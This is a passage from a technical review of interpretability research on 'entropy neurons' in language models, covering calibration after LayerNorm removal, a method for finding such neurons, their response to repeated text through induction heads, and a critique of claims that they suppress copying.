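Baroni and colleagues noticed that the models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats. The expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose to 0.034.

The size of that rise is uncertain because of an apparent misprint. Baroni and colleagues give the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The intended figure is almost certainly 0.019, which lies inside that interval and is close to the 0.022 they report for the original GPT-2 XL. The error would then have risen by about 80 per cent, rather than eighteenfold as the printed figure implies.

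The disabled entropy neurons probably contribute to the overconfidence. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three lowered the entropy by about 0.09 nats, roughly a quarter of the 0.33 nats lost in the model without LayerNorm. Weaker entropy neurons, which Baroni and colleagues didn't ablate, may account for some of the rest.

In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three entropy neurons in the control brought its average entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without LayerNorm. This match is consistent with losing the neurons explaining the whole difference in confidence, but doesn't prove it, because two models can have the same average entropy and be confident about different tokens. The model without LayerNorm also still had a loss about 0.06 higher, which shows that removing LayerNorm harms the model in ways that disabling these three neurons doesn't. Baroni and colleagues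 conclude that the model's overconfidence has more complicated causes.

In GPT-2 XL, removing LayerNorm may not explain the increase in confidence. Average entropy fell from 2.396 in the original model to 2.381 without LayerNorm, but it fell further, to 2.358, in the control, which had only ordinary fine-tuning. The calibration error was 0.022 in both the original and the control and 0.025 without LayerNorm, a much smaller rise than in GPT-2 Medium.

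Replacing every LayerNorm also changes much else in the model. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the residual vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, while without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that put at least 30 per cent of their attention on the first token falls from 55 to 45 per cent. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the attention and MLP blocks, which now receive inputs of more varied size, may also have become worse at representing uncertainty. They still listed the cause of the overconfidence as an open question when they presented the later version of the paper in 2026.

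A more selective experiment would fix only the final LayerNorm scale, fine-tune the model without the extra penalty, and compare its calibration with that of a model in which every LayerNorm except the final one is fixed. If entropy neurons are mainly responsible, the first model should be overconfident and the second should not.

Fine-tuning also can't show whether a model would develop entropy neurons without a variable scale, because GPT-2 already had them. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a layer that could help answer this, which starts training as an ordinary LayerNorm or RMSNorm and gradually becomes a fixed linear map. If researchers made this change to the final normalisation early enough in training, entropy neurons should not develop, because a long output vector in the null space would add to the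 weight-decay penalty without improving any prediction.

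## Which models have entropy neurons, and how they are identified

Most of the causal evidence so far comes from GPT-2. To look for entropy neurons in other models, Stolfo and colleagues used their findings about the GPT-2 neurons to design a search that anyone with a model's weights can repeat. Their searches and those of Tighidet and colleagues cover eleven models from six developers in total.

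### The search, step by step

The first four steps need only the weights. The fifth requires running the model on text.

1. **Prepare the weights.** Fold the gain of the final normalisation into the unembedding matrix and centre that matrix over the vocabulary. Centre the output weights of the last MLP block too if the model uses LayerNorm, but not if it uses RMSNorm.
2. **Decompose the unembedding matrix.** Sort its singular values and look for a sharp drop. The right singular vectors beyond the drop span the effective null space. If there is no clear drop, take a fixed share of the directions, such as the last 1 per cent.
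3. **Measure every neuron in the last MLP block.** Calculate its weight norm, its LogitVar (how unevenly its output vector affects the logits) and its null-space fraction $\rho$ (how much of the vector's length lies in the effective null space).
4. **Pick the outliers.** Plot the neurons and select those with very low LogitVar and very high $\rho$.
5. **Confirm by ablation.** Replace each candidate's activation with its mean and measure the change in loss, once with the LayerNorm scale free and once with it frozen. Record the entropy and the top-ranked token too.

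The ablations are cheap for neurons in the last layer. A single run of the model supplies $W_U\mathbf{x}$ and all the activations, and the weights supply $W_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ for each neuron. The logits after ablating neuron $i$ are then

$$\mathbf{z}^{-i} = \frac{W_U\mathbf{x} + (\bar{n}_i-n_i)\,W_U\mathbf{w}^{(i)}_{\text{out}}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x}^{-i})}+\mathbf{c}$$

Freezing the scale only requires dividing by the original $\sigma(\mathbf{x})$ instead of a recomputed value. The earlier layers don't have to run again, so one pass over the text is enough to test every neuron in the last layer.

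Stolfo and colleagues did the weight calculations on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. They measured the neurons' effects on one 80-gigabyte GPU, and the longest experiment took about 12 hours. They used fewer 256-token passages for larger models: 100 for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M, 50 for GPT-2 Medium and Phi-2, and 30 for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. The figures for Llama 2 7B come from 7,680 tokens, compared with 25,600 for GPT-2 Small.

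### Choosing the candidates

The fourth step leaves the most room for judgement, and researchers have carried it out in several ways. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norms, then takes the ten of these with the lowest LogitVar. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which studies how to estimate the uncertainty of models that answer from retrieved documents, ranks neurons by LogitVar alone.

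| Study | Weight norm | LogitVar | $\rho$ | Neurons selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | High | Low | Checked afterwards | 6 in GPT-2 Small |
| Baroni and colleagues | High, relative to LogitVar | Low | Not a criterion | 3 |
| Du and colleagues | Top quarter | Lowest | Not a criterion | 10 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Not a criterion | Low | High | About 6 to 14 |
| *INTRYGUE* | Not a criterion | Lowest | Not a criterion | 15 or 30 |

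Stolfo et al. and Tighidet et al. choose entropy neurons by eye from a scatter plot, and Tighidet et al. aim for the fewest neurons with strong characteristics. Selecting a fixed number avoids that judgement, but a rule that selects the ten best candidates will return ten neurons even from a model that has no entropy neurons. The number selected is therefore not an estimate of how many a model has.

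Comparing $\rho$ with chance would give a less arbitrary minimum. The last layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons. Among that many random directions, the highest $\rho$ would be about 0.14 for the 40-dimensional null space that Stolfo and colleagues use. For Llama-3-8B, with 14,336 neurons and a 96-dimensional null space, it would be about 0.20. A neuron below these values could easily overlap with the null space by chance, and one above them might still not be an entropy neuron, because even at a $\rho$ of 0.3, the component outside the null space is 95 per cent as long as the whole vector.

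LogitVar alone can be enough to find a group of neurons that affects entropy. *INTRYGUE* mean-ablated the top 30 entropy neurons while the models answered questions from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. This consistently lowered the entropy of the generated answers, whereas ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it. But a few of the 30 neurons could account for the effect, so the result doesn't show that each one affects entropy.

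### Results by model

The table combines the two searches. The last column gives $1-\text{DE}/\text{TE}$, Stolfo and colleagues' measure of the share of a neuron's effect that passes through the final normalisation. GPT-2 Small appears twice because the two groups set different boundaries for its null space.

| Model | Parameters | Normalisation | Null-space dimensions | Neurons selected | Share through normalisation | Study |
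|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | LayerNorm | 12 of 768 | 6 of 3,072 | About 80% | Stolfo and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | LayerNorm | About 10 of 1,024 | Not stated | Not stated separately | Stolfo and colleagues |
| Pythia 410M | 410 million | LayerNorm | About 10 of 1,024 | Not stated | 30–40% | Stolfo and colleagues |
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion | LayerNorm | About 20 of 2,048 | Not stated | 30–40% | Stolfo and colleagues |
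| Gemma 2B | 2.5 billion | RMSNorm | About 20 of 2,048 | Not stated | 30–40% | Stolfo and colleagues |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | LayerNorm | About 26 of 2,560 | Not stated | About 80% | Stolfo and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | RMSNorm | 40 of 4,096 | Not stated | About 80% | Stolfo and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | LayerNorm | 40 of 768 | 0.2% (about 6) | Not measured | Tighidet and colleagues |
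| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | LayerNorm | 48 of 2,048 | 0.15% (12) | Not measured | Tighidet and colleagues |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | LayerNorm | 48 of 2,048 | 0.11% (about 9) | Not measured | Tighidet and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | RMSNorm | 96 of 4,096 | 0.1% (about 14) | Not measured | Tighidet and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | RMSNorm | 96 of 4,096 | 0.07% (about 10) | Not measured | Tighidet and colleagues |

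Tighidet and colleagues give the share of entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 as 1.5 per cent in their main text, but 12 of 8,192 neurons is 0.15 per cent, which agrees with their appendix.

Tighidet and colleagues picked slightly more neurons in Llama-3-8B than in GPT-2 Small, but Llama-3-8B's last layer has almost five times as many neurons. The share selected therefore falls from 0.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small to 0.07 per cent in Llama-3-8B. This drop doesn't show that entropy neurons are rarer in larger models.

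Outside GPT-2, the most detailed evidence is for Llama 2 7B. Ablating the neurons that depend most on the normalisation changes the entropy but rarely changes the top-ranked token. Stolfo and colleagues show this by plotting the two changes against each other for the neurons in the last layer.

The plot complements the share because a neuron with a high share but almost no effect would appear near the origin. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B is 31.3228, in the last of the model's 32 layers. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its mean, the model's output entropy fell significantly, so the neuron makes the model less confident when its activation is above average.

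The evidence is weaker for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5. Tighidet and colleagues ablated the selected neurons in these models and recorded which answers changed, but not the entropy or the normalisation scale. Their results therefore don't show whether these neurons regulate confidence through the scale. The neurons' weights make them good candidates, but they haven't passed the fifth step.

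### Why the share through normalisation might differ

At a share of 80 per cent, the total effect of ablating a neuron is five times its direct effect. At 30 to 40 per cent, it is about 1.4 to 1.7 times the direct effect. The entropy neurons in Pythia and Gemma 2B therefore depend much less clearly on the scale than those in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training cause this, but they didn't investigate which ones.

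The type of normalisation can't explain the difference by itself, because each type appears on both sides. Phi-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, while Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B use RMSNorm. Weight tying doesn't explain it either, because GPT-2 and Gemma each use a single matrix for embedding and unembedding. The figures don't follow model size, since GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B are both at about 80 per cent and three models of intermediate size are well below them.

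A more promising explanation is that the directions treated as the null space affect the logits more in some models than in others. A neuron that writes along a singular direction has a direct effect proportional to that direction's singular value, but its effect on the scale doesn't depend on the singular value. Two neurons could therefore have the same $\rho$ and lengthen the residual stream equally, yet have very different direct effects. Xu found that the singular values of Pythia's unembedding matrices decline smoothly, without the sharp drop seen in GPT-2 Small. If the last 1 per cent of directions still affects Pythia's logits noticeably, its entropy neurons would have a larger direct effect, and a lower share of their total effect would come through the scale.

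This would be easy to check by comparing the smallest singular values of all seven models with their shares. Stolfo and colleagues plot these values only for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M, which isn't one of the seven. Their experiment on Pythia 160M suggests that dropout deepens the null space, so dropout could be part of the reason, but they didn't measure the share in either version of that model.

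Some of the difference could also come from the measure, which can understate the scale's role when the direct path and the scale path change the loss in opposite directions. Measuring the loss change from releasing the scale in Pythia and Gemma 2B would show whether it does.

### Short output vectors in Llama-3-8B

The original search relied on high weight norms. This criterion suits GPT-2 but not Llama-3-8B, where the output vectors of neurons with low LogitVar and high $\rho$ have lower norms than those in the rest of the layer. Tighidet and colleagues therefore dropped it from their selection.

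The way Llama models calculate activations gives a further reason to distrust the norm. In a gated MLP block, the kind that Llama-3-8B uses, each neuron has two vectors of input weights, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$, and its contribution to the residual stream is

$$\text{Swish}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the block's normalised input and Swish is a smooth nonlinear function. Doubling $\mathbf{u}$ and halving $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ leaves this product exactly the same. Two neurons could thus do identical work with output vectors of very different lengths. Weight decay favours an even split, because the sum of the squared lengths of $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ is smallest when they are equal, but a trained model needn't have reached that balance. GPT-2's activation function doesn't allow this exact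 trade, so the length of its output vectors is more informative.

A better criterion for gated models would be the typical size of a neuron's contribution to the residual stream. One could multiply the neuron's weight norm by the standard deviation of its activation and divide by the typical length of the residual stream. This requires running the model, but it measures what the LayerNorm scale responds to. It would also help separate entropy neurons from unused ones.

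The choice of criterion can change which neurons researchers study. Du and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B, a later model of the same size and design as Llama-3-8B, but considered only the 3,584 neurons with the largest norms. If the two models have similar neurons, this filter probably discarded many that Tighidet and colleagues would have selected. Neither group compared the two sets, and Du and colleagues didn't confirm theirs by ablation.

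### The same neurons after post-training

Du and colleagues investigated whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes during post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. They applied their rule to base models and to the finished "Instruct" versions. For two of the models, they also examined versions trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example conversations.

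| Base model | Compared with | Neurons in common, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Instruct | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 10 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Instruct | 9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | SFT | 8 |

The shared neurons also kept nearly the same weights. Du and colleagues divided each neuron's weight norm by the absolute value of the logarithm of its LogitVar, and this ratio averaged 0.088. Between the base and post-trained versions, the ratio changed on average by less than 1 per cent of that value in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, and by about 2 per cent in Llama 2.

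This is good evidence that a list of candidates from a base model also applies to its post-trained versions. Du and colleagues also conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence, but this doesn't follow. A neuron's output vector determines what the neuron does when it is active, but post-training could change how active the neuron is by changing its input weights or earlier layers. A neuron with identical output weights could then flatten the predictions of one version far more than those of the other. To test this, they would have had to record both versions' activations on the same text and compare the effects of ablation.

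### Neurons and directions that the search misses

All of these searches cover only the last MLP block. One of the earliest examples, the anti-entropy neuron L22.2882 in GPT2-medium-a, is in the second-to-last layer. A last-layer search would miss this neuron, which makes the model more confident, but would find L23.945, which has the opposite effect.

The weight calculations are easy to extend to earlier layers, since every neuron writes to the same residual stream and has a LogitVar and a $\rho$, but the results are harder to interpret. Neurons that help to create an attention sink, like the one Cancedda studied, could pass the first four steps without regulating confidence, because later layers erase the sink vector before the final normalisation. Confirming a candidate by ablation also takes more compute, because the attention and MLP blocks after the ablated neuron have to run again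 and their outputs may change.

A search for individual neurons could also miss a function that many neurons share. If 50 neurons each had a modest component along the same null-space direction, none might stand out, yet together they could change the scale considerably. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using a sparse autoencoder to look for directions in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a later model than the Gemma 2B in the table. They found a pair of opposed null-space directions whose combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the prediction. The method requires a trained autoencoder and doesn't identify which neurons write to these directions.

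### Larger and newer models

The largest models that Stolfo, Tighidet, Du and their colleagues searched for entropy neurons have 8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues also used the slightly larger Gemma-2-9B and a small Qwen model, but only to study how models refuse harmful requests. Xu examined the unembedding matrices of two Qwen3 models but didn't look for neurons that write to the near-null directions of those matrices.

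None of these groups searched a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. The weight calculations would work as before, with one set of neurons for each expert in the last layer. The ablation, however, should average and replace a neuron's activation only at the tokens that its expert processes. The neuron contributes nothing at other tokens, so using an average there would add output where there was none.

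The existing results can't show whether entropy neurons become stronger or weaker as models grow, because almost every increase in size in the table comes with a change in developer, training data or architecture. Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B are a fairer comparison, and both fall in the 30 to 40 per cent range, but the 1B model is less than two and a half times as large. EleutherAI trained the whole Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order. Running all five steps on every model in that family would test the effect of size much better.

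## What entropy neurons do on real text

Finding entropy neurons in a model doesn't show when they become active on ordinary text or whether they improve the model's predictions. Flattening a prediction lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, and the algebra used earlier for entropy also shows which.

### When a flatter prediction lowers the loss

Suppose a neuron lengthens the residual stream, so that the logits $\mathbf{s}$ shrink to $b\,\mathbf{s}$, and leave aside the fixed offset from the LayerNorm bias. If token $y$ comes next, the loss is

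$$\mathcal{L} = \ln Z - b\,s_y$$

where $Z$ is again the sum of the exponentials. When $b$ changes, $\ln Z$ changes at the rate $\mathbb{E}_p[s]$, the average logit weighted by the predicted probabilities. Therefore

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{db} = \mathbb{E}_p[s] - s_y$$

Shrinking the logits slightly lowers the loss exactly when the correct token's logit is below this average. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the average is 3.70, because the first token has most of the probability. Only the first token's logit is above it, so shrinking the logits slightly raises the loss if that token is correct and lowers it otherwise.

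| Correct token | Logit | Loss | Loss after halving all the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Second | 2 | 2.14 | 1.41 |
| Third | 0 | 4.14 | 2.41 |

Flattening a prediction is therefore a hedge against confident mistakes. Suppose the next token is always either the first or the third. Halving the logits raises the loss by 0.265 nats when the first token follows and lowers it by 1.735 when the third does. Halving therefore reduces the average loss if the third token follows more than 0.265 / (0.265 + 1.735), or about 13 per cent, of the time. The original prediction gave that token a probability of only 1.6 per cent, so the model would have to be badly overconfident for halving to help. A very slight flattening helps if the third token follows more than 7.5 per cent of the time.

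*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the loss is a convex function of $b$, with second derivative $\text{Var}_p(s)$. This extends the rule to larger changes. Any shrinking raises the loss if the correct token's logit starts above the average, but if it starts below, shrinking lowers the loss at first and can then raise it again. With logits of 4, 3 and 0 and the second token correct, the loss falls from 1.33 to 1.01 when the logits shrink to a quarter of their size, then rises towards 1.10 as they approach zero.

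Flattening a prediction can lower the loss only if the correct token's logit is below the probability-weighted average logit. The top-ranked token is never below this average, so flattening can't lower the loss when the model's first choice is right. It can also raise the loss when the first choice is wrong. Suppose two tokens have logits of 3 and 2.8 and twenty others have logits of 0, which gives an average of 1.88. If the second token is correct, flattening raises the loss because it moves probability to the other twenty.

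The condition can also be written with entropy. Since $H=\ln Z-b\,\mathbb{E}_p[s]$, subtracting the entropy from the loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}-H = b\left(\mathbb{E}_p[s]-s_y\right)$$

Slightly flattening a prediction therefore lowers the loss exactly when the loss is larger than the entropy. Mattei and Loureiro show that the same holds for averages over many predictions that share one temperature. At the best shared temperature, the average loss equals the average entropy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) contains an earlier version of this condition, in which the average logit of the correct answers equals the average logit expected under the model's own probabilities.

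Baroni and colleagues found that ablating entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy much more than the loss. This may be because, near the best temperature, a small change of scale barely affects the average loss but still changes the entropy.

If the model is already well calibrated on average, an entropy neuron can lower the loss only by flattening some predictions more than others. Mattei and Loureiro mention calibration methods that use a separate neural network to calculate a temperature for each input. An entropy neuron could have a similar effect inside the language model if it is most active where the model would otherwise be overconfident.

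### Two neurons that act as a hedge

Stolfo and colleagues examined this trade-off in GPT-2 Small, using neuron 11.2378, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. They clipped its activation at its mean, which removes its bursts and leaves lower activations unchanged, and compared the loss on each token with and without the clipping.

The neuron's activity slightly raised the loss where the model ranked the correct token first and the loss was already low, but lowered it where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage of web text, for example, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but another token came next. Neuron 11.2378 became active at "Mes" and reduced the resulting spike in the loss.

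The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B, 31.3228, shows the same pattern. Clipping it lowered the loss on correct predictions and raised the loss on incorrect ones.

These results confirm that both neurons flatten predictions on ordinary text, but they don't show that the neurons are active at the right times. A fixed increase in temperature would also raise the loss on correct predictions and lower it on confidently wrong ones. Showing that the timing is useful would require comparing each neuron with a constant temperature that raises average entropy by the same amount. If the neuron gives a lower average loss, it must be flattening the predictions that benefit most.

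In GPT-2 Medium, variation in the top entropy neurons' activations seems to improve predictions on average, since ablating any one of these neurons raised the loss. The improvement is small, though, and neither Baroni and colleagues nor Stolfo and colleagues compared their neurons with a matched constant temperature.

### Repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues studied repeated text in more detail because it often makes a language model very confident. If a passage has already contained "Ada Lovelace", the model can predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". Attention heads called induction heads make this possible. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it then and raises that token's logit.

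They made 200-token sequences by repeating 100 tokens of web text once. They report using 100 such sequences in the main text of their paper but 500 in the appendix. As expected, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second copy. The average activations of four of the six selected entropy neurons (11.584, 11.2378, 11.2123 and 11.2910) also changed substantially. In both GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B, entropy neurons were among the last-layer neurons whose activations changed most.

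To see what these changes did, they clipped each neuron's activation in the second copy at its mean from the first. Clipping 11.2378 had by far the largest effect, reducing entropy by up to 70 per cent. The neuron was therefore making the model much less confident than it would otherwise have been.

The percentage is so large partly because the entropy is already low when the model is copying. For instance, multiplying logits of 4, 2 and 0 by 1.75 cuts the entropy by 68 per cent, but only from 0.44 to 0.14 nats. A 70 per cent fall from a high starting entropy would change the prediction much more.

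In these sequences, the neuron lowers the model's confidence in predictions that are nearly always right. Because the second copy is always exact, this usually raises the loss. Repetition is less reliable in ordinary text. A writer who has mentioned "Mr. Smith" may follow the next "Mr." with a different name, so a model trained on such text should predict repetitions with less than full confidence. The artificial sequences show clearly what the neuron does, but they are a poor test of whether it is useful.

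Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 1,000 passages of web text in which a run of six tokens occurs twice. They left out passages where a token repeated within the run. This time they clipped each neuron at its mean activation on random text. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it reduced the entropy by at most 20 per cent.

The effect may be smaller for natural repetition because the repeated sequences are shorter. The neuron's activation tends to keep rising as a repetition continues, and it has much less time to rise over six tokens than over 100. Testing natural repetitions of different lengths would separate the effect of length from the effect of artificial text.

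### A neuron that is most active at the start

Neuron 11.2870, by contrast, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition. It raises the entropy in both the artificial and the natural sequences.

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that 11.2870 makes the model more cautious when a repetition may have just begun. After a single repeated token, such as the "Mr." in the earlier example, the text could easily continue in a new way, whereas after fifty in a row, the whole passage is far more likely to be a copy.

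Neuron 11.2378 doesn't fit this simple picture, because its activation rises as evidence for an exact copy accumulates. This may be because the induction heads keep raising the copied token's logit as the match gets longer, which would make the model overconfident without a growing correction. One could test this by measuring how often natural repetitions of each length continue, and comparing that with the model's confidence with and without the neuron.

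### How induction heads affect the neurons

Repetition could have changed the entropy neurons' activations without involving the induction heads. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues forced selected induction heads to attend only to the first token, the attention sink that heads usually attend to when inactive, and recorded how the entropy neurons responded. This stops the copying while keeping each head's output within the range it normally produces.

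They chose L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5), L5H5 and L6H9, the three heads in GPT-2 Small that attend most reliably to the token after an earlier match. For comparison, they disabled six other heads from layers 5 and 6 that also tend to attend to the first token but show almost no induction behaviour.

In the second copy, neuron 11.2378's activation normally averaged about 9. Disabling L5H1 alone reduced this to about 4. Disabling L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but disabling them along with L5H1 brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Disabling the comparison heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the induction heads, and L5H1 in particular, drive the neuron's response to repetition.

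Neurons 11.584, 11.2123 and 11.2910 responded in much the same way. Head L5H1 raises the activation of neuron 11.2870 on the first few repeated tokens and lowers it afterwards. Earlier work found that L5H1 specialises in long repetitions, which could explain how it helps restrict this neuron's activity to those first tokens.

### A general signal of repetition

An induction head's output could affect an entropy neuron by carrying information about the particular token to copy, such as "Lovelace", or a general signal that the text is repeating itself. A neuron that adjusts confidence would need only the general signal, because it scales all the logits together.

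To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each induction head's output with its average over the second copy. Averaging over many different tokens removes most of the information about any one of them but keeps what they have in common. Disabling L5H1 lowered the activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4, while averaging the head's output lowered it only to about 8. About four-fifths of the head's effect on the neuron therefore seems to come from the general signal.

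However, the signal alone isn't enough to activate the neurons. When Stolfo and colleagues put the same averaged output into the first copy, where nothing is repeated, the entropy neurons barely responded. They speculate, but didn't test, that a later component activates the neurons only if signals are present from both the induction heads and heads that detect duplicate tokens.

The results could also mean that the neurons respond to high confidence in general, and that repetition is only one cause of it. Disabling L5H1 makes the model less confident, so it would reduce the neurons' activations under this explanation too. When only that head's output is averaged, the other induction heads can still copy the right token, so the model could stay confident and the neurons active. In the first copy, where the model has nothing to copy, an averaged output wouldn't make it confident about any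 particular token, so the neurons' activations would stay low. Comparing repeated and unrepeated passages on which the model is equally confident would show which explanation is right.

### What is still unknown about the circuit

The induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, and the entropy neurons are in layer 11, the last layer. To find out whether the heads act on the neurons directly, Stolfo and colleagues applied LayerNorm to each earlier component's output and calculated its dot product with a neuron's input weights, which gives the component's direct contribution to the neuron's input. They compared repeated sequences with versions in which different text replaced the first 100 tokens, so that the last 100 no longer repeated anything.

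The induction heads contribute strongly and directly to neuron 11.2870, but not to the other five neurons. For those, the largest direct contributions come from attention head L11H8 and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these components pass the induction heads' signal on to the five neurons.

The signs of the contributions support this. For neurons that become more active during repetition, the heads' direct contribution is often negative, and repetition makes it more negative. Yet disabling the heads lowers the neurons' activations. The heads must therefore also have a positive effect, through something between them and the neurons, that outweighs the negative direct one.

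The intermediate components are only candidates, because a large direct contribution doesn't show that a component is responding to the induction heads. One could check by disabling L5H1, recording how the outputs of L11H8 and the three MLP blocks change, and then restoring those outputs one at a time. If restoring one output brings back an entropy neuron's activation, that component carries at least part of the signal. All of the head experiments used GPT-2 Small, so it isn't known whether the entropy neurons in Llama 2 7B depend on induction heads in the same way.

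### Do entropy neurons hold back copying?

Induction heads copy from the context and also activate entropy neurons, so the neurons might serve to limit copying. Tighidet and colleagues ran experiments with contradictory prompts, but their figures support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that entropy neurons suppress copying in a range of models.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues built the prompts for an earlier study, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024). They started from ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts such as the cities where companies have their headquarters. They asked each model to complete every fact and treated its answer as what it had memorized, even if false. They dropped facts whose subject resembles the answer, such as "Princeton University Press is located in Princeton", leaving about 3,600 facts.

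For each remaining fact, they picked the three alternatives of the same kind that the model considered least likely. They used each alternative to write a prompt with a false statement followed by the same sentence without its ending, as in "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by". This gave roughly 10,000 prompts per model. An answer of "Toyota" counts as copied, "Microsoft" as remembered, and anything else as "other". The models usually copied the false answer.

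The "other" group is mixed and can include answers that come from the model's memory. For example, when a prompt stated that Harney County has its capital in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B correctly answered "Burns". This counts as "other" because the model had said "Oregon" when asked without the false statement.

In the later study, Tighidet and colleagues compared mean-ablating a model's entropy neurons with mean-ablating 100 random sets of other last-layer neurons, each the same size. The first column of figures in the table gives the percentage of all answers that changed group. The other columns give percentages of the answers that started in each group, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

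| Model | All changes | Remembered to copied | Other to copied | Copied to remembered or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.0) |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.0) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.5 (0.2) |

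The overall changes amount to roughly 10 to 100 prompts per model. If the neurons normally favour memory over the context, switching them off should turn remembered answers into copied ones. Mistral-7B was the only model where this happened clearly more often than with the average random set. In Phi-1.5 the difference was 0.2 percentage points, and in the other three models it happened less often.

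The evidence for the claim comes mainly from the "other" answers. In every model except Mistral-7B, these became copied answers several times as often as in the random sets. But the ablation also changed answers in other ways. In Llama-3-8B, 3.1 per cent of the "other" answers became remembered answers, compared with 0.1 per cent for the random sets. In GPT-2 Small, 6.2 per cent of the remembered answers became "other", compared with 2.6 per cent for the random sets.

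### Why the percentages are easy to misread

Each percentage refers to a different starting group, so a small percentage of a large group can represent more changed answers than a large percentage of a small one. The clearest case is Llama-3-8B, where the ablation changed 0.4 per cent of copied answers, about 0.9 per cent of remembered ones and over 9 per cent of the rest. The overall figure was 0.5 per cent, which is possible only if copied answers made up the great majority, probably more than four-fifths.

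On that basis, 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of all answers moved away from copying, and only about 0.1 per cent moved towards it. Ablating the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B therefore probably made copying slightly less common, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The published figures are rounded, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. The raw counts for each change would remove that uncertainty. They are also worth checking for Phi-1.5, where the changes in the two directions may nearly cancel.

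Tighidet and colleagues give narrow margins around the averages for the random sets, such as 0.6 ± 0.2 for remembered answers that became copied in Mistral-7B, and describe them as three standard deviations. These margins are too narrow to describe how much individual random sets differ, because about nine of the 100 sets changed at least as many of Mistral-7B's answers overall as the entropy neurons did. The margins more likely describe the uncertainty of the average, so a result well outside them could still be fairly common among single random sets.

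The ranking against the random sets also depends on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons ranked above 99 per cent of the sets when the replacement value was the mean, but above only 84 per cent with the median and about 60 per cent with the most common activation. The drop was similar in Pythia-1.4B, from 92.5 per cent to 74.5 and 68.5 per cent. The entropy neurons stayed at or above the 98th percentile for all three values only in GPT-2 Small and Phi-1.5.

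### Rescaling can't explain the changed answers

Even where the shifts are real, the LayerNorm scale can't have caused them by itself, because greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token and rescaling alone doesn't change which token ranks highest. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B also have no offset, so the experiment would have produced the same answers with the normalisation scale frozen. In these two models, it measures the neurons' small direct effect on the logits, the part of their behaviour least related to regulating confidence.

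Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear change to the logits that never alters the top choice. Any neuron that also adds a small amount to some logits must therefore change the top choice in some possible predictions, those where the two leading tokens are close enough.

Directions with small singular values also matter most in close decisions, as a further experiment by Xu shows. Xu replaced the part of the residual stream in the bottom 5 per cent of directions with the same part from another text, whose top-ranked token was the original text's second choice. In almost every model, this moved the odds towards the second choice more than random replacements of the same length did. Xu kept the normalisation scale fixed throughout, so the effect was direct. Xu didn't test entropy neurons, but the same direct effect could explain how ablating them tips a close decision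 between "Toyota" and "Microsoft".

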